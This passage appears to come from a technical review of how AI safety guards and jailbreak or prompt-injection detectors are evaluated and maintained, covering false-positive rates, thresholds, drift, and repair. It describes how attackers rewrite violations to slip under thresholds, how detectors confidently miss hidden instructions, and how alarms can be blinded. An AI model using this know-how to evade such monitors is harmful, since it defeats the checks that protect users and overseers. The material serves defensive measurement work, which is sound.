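| 1,000 chats about chemistry | 3.4% |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test | 1.50% |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a much harder science test | 26.05% |

The first two rows count only blocks beyond the assistant's own refusals. If 1% of conversations are about chemistry, the 3.4% rate for chemistry adds only 0.03 percentage points to the overall rate, so a problem that a chemist would notice within a day barely changes the average. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such errors at the same level of protection, which suggests that the smaller ones could not interpret the harder chemistry.

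### Thresholds and rankings that do not transfer

The false-positive rate in a report may be a target the developers set rather than a rate they measured. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested whether such targets hold on real traffic. They studied jailbreak detectors that read an assistant's internal signals, and set each threshold to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a collection of tidy written instructions. On prompts from real users, a detector called MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the assistant. With only 200 Dolly prompts, chance could have pushed the rate to about 9%, but most of the detectors they tested exceeded that.

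Setting the threshold on real users' prompts brought MTK's rate back to between 3.2% and 5.4%. The stricter threshold also lowered recall: for the assistant Llama 2, MTK's average recall over twelve families of attack dropped from 96.5% to 57.0%.

The averages hide near-total failures. On Llama 3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 for one attack family but caught only 0.2% of its attacks. These attacks scored higher than most benign prompts but lower than the top 5%, where the threshold was set. On Llama 2, recall for the same family rose from 11% to 100% as the false-positive rate increased from 5.4% to 7.6%. Reporting only the AUROC, or only recall at one threshold, would not show how sharply recall changes with the threshold.

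With the false-positive rate limited to 1%, none of the detectors that read internal signals had an average recall above 41.6%. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a detector with 41.6% recall and a 1% false-positive rate has a precision of about 0.04.

Zhuowen Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, compared fifteen prompt-injection detectors on the text that tools return to agents. To collect examples known to be benign, Liu ran the correct tool calls for each task in two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, without any attack or language model. Agent operators could do the same with their own tools.

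False-positive rates ranged from zero to over 90%. Detectors ranked similarly on the two benchmarks (rank correlation 0.67), but their behaviour on ordinary prose didn't predict these rates. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages, 30.1% of AgentDojo outputs and 66.9% of τ-bench outputs. Because a task involves several outputs, flagging 30.1% of them would have interrupted 69.1% of the AgentDojo tasks. A false-positive rate therefore needs a stated unit, such as outputs or tasks.

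PIGuard's recall varied widely between benchmarks. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and code, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. Its published training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, though not the attacks that Liu used for testing. The training data also contained 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu inserted into τ-bench, but as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing those attacks and 55.8% of the outputs containing attacks absent from its training data, so training on an attack's wording did not help when the surrounding text was unfamiliar. Horizon-Labs, the best detector on both agent benchmarks, was trained on similar tool outputs. Liu found no overlap with either benchmark in the training sources that could be checked.

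### How many benign items a test needs

When violations are rare, the tolerable false-positive rate is so low that a typical test can't measure it. Suppose a guard flags none of n benign items. If its true rate is F, the chance of this result is (1 − F)ⁿ. Setting the chance to 5% gives the same 95% limit of about 3/n as for an audit that finds no violations:

F = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With no false alarms in 3,000 items, the rate is probably below 0.1%. With none in 300, it could be 1%.

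The full-text detector in Abbasi's study flagged none of 825 negatives, so its true false-positive rate could be as high as 0.4%. At that rate, its precision would be 0.77 at a prevalence of 2% and about 0.16 at a prevalence of 0.1%, instead of 1. Horizon-Labs flagged none of 339 outputs from AgentDojo, so its false-positive rate there could be as high as 0.9%. On 1,533 outputs from τ-bench, its false-positive rate was 0.7%.

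A test with 3,000 items and no allowance for errors is also hard to pass. A guard with a true rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would produce 1.5 false alarms on average and have only a 22% chance of producing none. Larger tests can allow a few false alarms and still show that the rate is below 0.1%:

| False alarms allowed | Benign items needed | Chance that a guard with a true rate of 0.05% passes |
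|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 31% |
| 5 | 10,500 | 57% |
| 10 | 17,000 | 77% |

These numbers are inversely proportional to the limit. For a limit of 0.009%, the smallest possible test would need more than 33,000 benign items.

An operator with live traffic can collect that many benign messages without labeling them all, because nearly every live message is benign. The operator can run the guard on 100,000 random messages and label only the ones it flags, which takes 200 labels at a flag rate of 0.2%. The false positive rate is then the number of false alarms divided by 100,000, with a negligible error from the few violations in the denominator. Labels for flagged messages alone don't measure recall.

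The calculation assumes that items are independent. Ten paraphrases of one prompt, or ten outputs from one task, contain less information than ten unrelated messages. Abbasi therefore calculated the AgentDojo intervals by resampling whole groups of sessions that shared a user task. Shire and Kim point out that variation between training runs, which many papers report, is a separate source of uncertainty from the limited number of test items, and they report both.

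### What a multi-label test report should state

The report should give the share of violations in the test data and the live prevalence used to recalculate precision, for each category and overall. When the live prevalence is uncertain, reporting precision at several prevalences, such as 0.03%, 0.1% and 0.3%, is more honest than reporting a single number.

Evaluators should report where the benign items came from, what share of them are hard negatives, and whether training used the same source. Giving a separate false-positive rate for each kind of benign item lets operators reweight the results for their own traffic. For a single category, evaluators should also report whether the negatives include violations of other categories, because a privacy violation that the guard flags as fraud is a false positive for fraud but a correct flag for the guard as a whole.

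The essential figures for each category are the number of violations tested and the recall, false-positive rate and precision at the threshold the operator will use. The report should also identify the data used to set that threshold, which must not be the test data. Average precision at a stated prevalence is also useful for comparing models.

The report should give a false-positive rate measured directly on the guard's combined decision. Combined recall depends on the mix of violations. If a guard catches 95% of fraud messages and 60% of self-harm messages, its combined recall is 77.5% on a test with equal numbers of each, but 91.5% on live traffic where 90% of violations are fraud and the rest are self-harm. An operator who sees only the 91.5% won't learn that the guard misses two in five self-harm messages.

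Every rate needs a confidence interval and the counts behind it. For example, Sharma and colleagues' 0.38% is 19 of 5,000 conversations, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.2% to 0.6%. Checking many categories raises the chance that at least one bound is wrong. To show with 95% confidence that all 14 categories of a guard like Iris have false-positive rates below 0.1%, a test with no false alarms would need about 5,600 benign items, compared with 3,000 for a single category.

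## When attacks and ordinary traffic change

The correction for rarity, the label-free prevalence estimates and the reweighted test results all assume prior shift, in which only the class shares change. In live traffic, the class shares are seldom all that changes. Attackers notice which messages get through and rewrite the rest. New products bring benign messages unlike any the guard has scored before. A new policy can turn a previously benign message into a violation. *A Systematic Study of Online Class Imbalance Learning with Concept Drift* (2017) uses spam as its example of change within a class and notes that several kinds of change often occur together.

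Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, measured the effect of adding a rule that counts an assistant's agreement to help with a harmful request as a violation, even if the answer contains nothing harmful. Llama Guard 3 and a classifier called Beaver were trained to recognise only harmful content. On one dataset, their recall was about 12 percentage points lower for the new rule than for the rules they were trained on. A prevalence correction can't close such a gap, because it moves all scores in the same direction.

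### A correction that makes matters worse

Suppose a guard sorts a million messages into three score bands. Prevalence is 0.1%, so 1,000 messages are violations, and the operator reviews every message with at least a 1% chance of being one. Attackers then rewrite half of the violations so that they score lower, but prevalence stays the same.

| Score band | Benign messages | Violations before | Violations after | Actual risk before | Actual risk after | Risk after the "correction" |
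|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 200 | 800 | 400 | 80% | 67% | 67% |
| Middle | 9,850 | 150 | 275 | 1.5% | 2.7% | 0.8% |
| Low | 988,950 | 50 | 325 | 0.005% | 0.03% | 0.003% |

Before the attack, the high and middle bands, which reviewers saw, contained 95% of violations. Afterwards, they still contained 95% of the familiar violations but only 40% of the rewritten ones. Since half of all violations were now rewritten, overall recall fell to 67.5%.

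The operator now estimates prevalence from the share of traffic in the high band, which has fallen from 0.1% to 0.06%. The flag-rate formula gives a prevalence of 0.05%, half the true value, and the EM algorithm gives almost the same estimate. Adjusting the scores to this estimate halves the odds of each one. The middle band's estimated risk drops to 0.8%, below the review limit, although its actual risk has nearly doubled. Reviewers therefore stop looking at that band, and recall falls to 40%.

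A real fall in prevalence would have produced almost the same scores, so the operator needs labels to notice the mistake. If reviewers labeled 2,000 messages from the middle band, they would find about 54 violations, while the corrected scores predict 15.

### The record from spam filtering

Spam filtering has the longest record of changes in attacks and ordinary traffic. In *"In vivo" spam filtering*, Fawcett drew mainly on email from 2002 to argue that researchers should stop treating spam as a fixed classification task.

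The proportion of spam ranged from 16.6% to 88.2% across research collections, and from 32% to 90% across the days of a single month in one person's email. The odds of spam on the lowest and highest of those days differ by a factor of 19, so a correction that is right for one would be badly wrong for the other. Fawcett concluded that no fixed prior will be correct, and suggested averaging recent estimates with more weight on the latest ones.

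Losing a legitimate email is worse than seeing a spam, but how much worse depends on the user and on whether the filter deletes messages or only moves them to another folder, so researchers assumed different ratios. One team used a threshold of 0.999, which under the cost rule means assuming that a lost email is 999 times as harmful as a spam that gets through. Graham's filter counted words from legitimate email twice, which Fawcett interprets as a ratio of two.

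The content of spam changed too. Some words appeared all year, while others surged for a week or two with a particular scam. In April 2003, spammers sent many adverts for playing cards showing wanted Iraqis. The campaign soon faded, and most of the words specific to it stopped being useful evidence of spam. Spammers also adapted as filters began to check subject lines and then message text, disguising telltale words and padding messages with ordinary ones.

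Fawcett documented changes in the email but did not measure how much accuracy filters lost as a result. Thirteen years later, the review *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (2016) still found that most earlier evaluations had not tried to deal with drift. Neighbouring fields have better measurements. For example, *DRIFT* (2026) reports that detectors of malicious internet domains miss sharply more of them as years pass after training.

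In a 14-month test of malware detection, *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) found that ranking can stay almost perfect while a threshold fails. The detector's AUROC never fell below 0.9986, but a threshold meant to flag 0.1% of benign files flagged 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another. At a prevalence of 0.1% and a recall of 96%, an increase in the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.62% would reduce precision from 49% to 13%. Malware families absent from the training data also grew from 1.3% to 18% of a month's malware, and the detector caught less of it. Retraining every month kept the false-positive rate below 0.2% in all but one month.

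Piet, Chow and colleagues (*JailbreaksOverTime*, 2025) trained a jailbreak detector on one month of data from 2023. When they left it unchanged, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. Retraining it weekly on its own predictions raised average recall from 95.8% to 99.7% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and retraining on correct labels did no better.

This worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly. Piet and colleagues warn that it fails against completely new techniques, which the detector would label as benign and then learn to ignore. Their data may also understate the problem, because they sampled most of the attacks from 76 published jailbreaks according to popularity and assumed that attackers did not know about the detector.

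### Confident misses

A cascade that rechecks only uncertain messages will not recheck an attack with a score near zero. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) studied such misses in three prompt-injection detectors: ProtectAI v2 and two sizes of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the benign messages in a collection of standalone prompts, then kept it fixed for tests on jailbreaks, harmless prompts with suspicious wording, and documents with hidden instructions.

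The detectors missed only 1% to 14% of the jailbreaks. Two detectors missed 69% of the hidden instructions that changed the form of the assistant's output, such as its language, and the third missed 97% of them.

Biswas's main measure, severity, is the average of 1 − score over the missed attacks. It was at least 0.99 in every test with enough misses to calculate it, largely because the thresholds were low, between 0.004 and 0.028. A missed attack has to score below the threshold, so severity could not have been lower than 0.97.

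Biswas also compared calibration error over all items with calibration error over attacks alone. On documents with hidden scams or misinformation, the larger Prompt-Guard-2 had an overall error of 0.062 but an error of 0.907 on the attacks. Only 7% of those items were attacks, though, so a classifier that gave every item a score of 0.07 would have an overall error of zero and an error of 0.93 on the attacks. Biswas proved that m confident misses among N items can add at most m/N to the overall error, so their effect vanishes as attacks become rarer. The error on attacks was already between 0.59 and 0.93 on the original prompts, so the shift did not create the problem.

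Biswas tried 210 hidden instructions on two small open models with no other defence, and 41% worked on one and 43% on the other. Attacks that the two larger detectors missed succeeded about as often (38% to 44%) as those they caught (37% to 46%). The intervals are wide enough to allow a modest difference, but there is no sign that the detectors missed mainly attacks that would have failed anyway. They missed 53% to 68% of the attacks that worked.

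The fixed thresholds failed on benign material as well. ProtectAI v2 wrongly flagged 1% of the original benign prompts but 40% of benign documents.

### Reweighting compared with new labels

In live traffic, the share of each class and the errors within each class usually change together, which makes it hard to tell which repair works. Priye, Wang and colleagues (*Available Guardrails*, 2026) changed them separately in an experiment on requests to a digital assistant. A classifier predicted what the user wanted, and the system acted only on predictions above a certified threshold. To be certified, a threshold had to pass a statistical test, on fresh labelled examples, that precision was at least 90%.

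One experiment simulated pure prior shift by increasing the share of requests outside the classifier's scope to 30%. With the old threshold, precision fell to 75.3%. Other runs kept the requests the same but turned some confident, correct predictions into errors. Coverage in the table is the share of requests on which the system could still act.

| Change | Repair | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
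| More requests out of scope | Reweighting by the true shares | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| More requests out of scope | Reweighting by estimated shares | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| Added errors, 5% severity | Recalibration on new labels | 91.3% | 51.7% |
| Added errors, 10% severity | Recalibration on new labels | nothing certified | 0% |

Under pure prior shift, reweighting raised precision, but only using the true shares brought it back above 90%, and coverage fell by more than half. Reweighting could not correct for the added errors, because the mix of requests had not changed and so did not reveal them. New labels worked at 5% severity. At 10%, errors were probably too common, even among the most confident predictions, for any threshold to meet the target.

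Certification also needs many more labels as the error rate approaches the maximum allowed. Priye and colleagues calculate that an 80% chance of certifying each of fifty groups at 90% precision requires 450 labelled examples per group if the group's true error rate is 5%, and 13,407 if it is 9%. Monitoring was also slow, as a monitor that labelled 5% of traffic caught added errors of 2.5% severity within 2,000 checks in only 11.3% of cases.

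A guard has the same problem when attackers find wording that it confidently scores as safe, although the researchers studied a task other than content moderation and inserted the errors artificially.

### What each signal can show

Suppose a guard with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% normally flags 1.09% of traffic at a prevalence of 0.1%. One week the flag rate doubles. Violations may have become 13 times as common, or a new product may have changed benign traffic and doubled the false-positive rate. The flag rate alone can't distinguish these cases, but reviewing 100 flagged messages would. Reviewers normally find about eight violations among them. They would find about 55 if violations had become more common, and about four if the false-positive rate had doubled.

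A new attack that evades the guard and a fall in prevalence both reduce the number of violations among the flags, so telling them apart also takes an audit of unflagged messages:

| Signal | More violations | Fewer violations | Benign messages score higher | Violations rewritten to score lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | rises | falls | rises | falls |
| Precision among flags | rises | falls | falls | falls |
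| Violation rate among unflagged messages | rises | falls | about the same | rises |

Precision and the audit of unflagged messages together distinguish all four cases if only one change happens at a time. The audit takes more work than measuring precision. In the three-band example, reviewers who read 20,000 low-scoring messages would find about one violation before the attack and six or seven after it.

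An operator can use flag rates for each category, product and language to see where traffic has changed and decide which traffic to label. If flags for privacy violations rise only in a newly launched product, a change in benign traffic is a likely explanation. A news event, however, may increase both harmless discussion of a topic and related violations.

A histogram of all scores contains more information than the flag rate. Under pure prior shift, the proportions of violations and benign messages change, but each class keeps its old score distribution. A new cluster of scores where neither class used to have many therefore rules out pure prior shift. A histogram consistent with pure prior shift doesn't confirm it, because new benign messages may happen to score just as violations do.

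Even a direct search for unfamiliar messages does not show whether they are harmful. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that the security company Sangfor runs in production. The system measures how far each conversation is from the ten most similar training examples and groups the most distant conversations. Once a group has 30 members, specialists decide whether it is a new type of harm, a harmless change or noise. A threat that appears once in 100,000 messages would take about three million messages to produce 30 examples.

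### Automatic alarms and adaptation

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tests alarms for distribution shift that need no labels. The main alarm compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed set of benign scores, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Leong ran 800 tests with four guards and five types of shifted prompt. Each test used 500 harmless prompts, then 300 shifted ones that were mostly harmful.

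The alarm went off in all 800 tests. In 86.8% of them, there were no false alarms, either before the shift began or on a matching stream without a shift. The average delay was about 40 messages with the smaller window.

These streams changed abruptly from entirely harmless to mostly harmful. When Leong simulated traffic in which only some messages shifted, the KS alarm detected at least 80% of shifts only once the shifted messages made up 20% of the total. Two methods that add up small deviations over time needed only 4%, the lowest share tested, but took more than 900 messages. A rise in violations from 0.1% to 1% would be serious for an operator but still far below 4%.

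Varied benign traffic also set off the KS alarm, whose false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when the harmless prompts came from several sources, including creative writing and code. Setting the alarm threshold on similarly mixed traffic reduced the rate to 2.6%. Because the alarm uses only scores, it can miss an attack that makes harmful messages score like benign ones. In 40 tests with attacks designed to fool one guard, the alarm on that guard's scores missed the attack 38 times.

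After an alarm, Leong's system tries to adapt its conformal thresholds without new labels by giving more weight to old calibration messages that resemble the new traffic. It measures resemblance by training a small classifier to tell old messages from new ones. For three of the four guards, this classifier separated the two perfectly, so every old message received the same minimum weight and the reweighting had no real effect.

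For each message, the system outputs the set of labels it can't rule out. On one collection of jailbreaks, compressing the guard's internal representation of each message to 32 numbers raised the share of sets containing the true label from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard 3 and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. But a set with both "safe" and "unsafe" always contains the true label without classifying the message, and Leong did not measure how often the system produced such sets.

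Sandoval and Topcu's alarm uses two small probes of the guard's internal state. One estimates the chance that a "safe" verdict is wrong and the other the chance that an "unsafe" verdict is wrong, so the alarm indicates whether the guard is missing violations or blocking too much. Sandoval and Topcu tested it by gradually mixing ten unfamiliar categories of harm into recorded traffic for Llama Guard 3. The alarm detected the change in all 100 runs, when the new material made up a median of 11.5% of traffic, but it also went off in 14 of 90 runs without any new material. A KS alarm on the guard's ordinary scores detected all 100 changes at a median of 13.4% and had no false alarms in the 90 runs. The probes are therefore more useful for showing the direction of the error than for improving detection.

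### Choosing a repair

An alarm should lead to a labelled audit, and the audit should determine the repair:

| What the labels show | Repair |
|---|---|
| Prevalence has changed, and scores corrected for it match the violation rate in each band | Adjust the prior |
| Violations still score higher than benign messages, but scores no longer match the rates in the bands | Refit the calibrator |
| Scores are accurate, but costs or review capacity have changed | Move the threshold |
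| A threshold set for a false-positive limit now exceeds it, while ranking remains good | Move the threshold |
| Many new violations score no higher than benign messages | Retrain, or add a different detector |

**Adjusting the prior** needs the least data, but the operator should base the adjustment on an audit that includes low-scoring messages. In the three-band example, an estimate from high-scoring messages alone led to the wrong repair. If the corrected scores are too high or too low in only some bands, the operator should refit the calibrator instead.

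Moving the threshold can be enough even when recall has fallen sharply. Biswas also tested a general-purpose language model as a detector. At its fixed threshold, the model missed 80.5% of the hidden instructions that changed the assistant's output, but it generally scored them higher than benign documents (AUROC 0.909) and flagged only 0.1% of benign documents. A lower threshold would have caught more attacks within the original 1% limit. ProtectAI v2 had an AUROC of 0.424 on the same material, which is worse than chance, so no threshold could have made it useful there.

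Updating the assistant can also require a new threshold if the guard reads the assistant's internal state. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) describes earlier work in which such an update preserved the ranking but changed the false-positive rate at the old threshold. It also describes a security team that refits its thresholds at every release of its detector, using only benign scores and therefore no examples of violations.

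Retraining is the slowest repair and affects all the others. Sandoval and Topcu therefore first tried refitting their probes, which can reverse the guard's verdicts without changing the guard. This met their standard in 79 of 100 episodes, with a median of 600 labels. The standard was lenient because recall and wrongful blocking each only had to stay within five percentage points of their earlier values. Recall improved in only 44 of the 79 successful repairs.

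In one episode, refitting failed even with 3,720 labels. Retraining the guard on 480 examples raised its recall by 6.3 percentage points, but the retrained guard blocked too many benign messages in four of five runs. Refitting the probes on the retrained guard fixed this problem in all five runs.

Retraining can be quick when developers have prepared for it. Ming and colleagues report that Sangfor's system adapts to a new threat in 16 to 24 hours, with about two hours of human work. The system generates harmful and harmless examples on the same subject so that the guard doesn't learn to flag the subject itself. In two months, it handled 14 of 15 new threats without engineers taking over. Each batch starts with equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, and later steps change the mix again, so the new version's scores need a new calibration and prevalence correction before the operator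 sets thresholds.

The alarm also needs a new reference after a repair, and the new reference can hide later attacks. Sandoval and Topcu added each new type of harm to the reference traffic after repairing the system. After several rounds, attack material made up more than half of one reference. In two of five such sequences, the next type of harm set off no alarm, so no audit measured how much of it the guard had missed.
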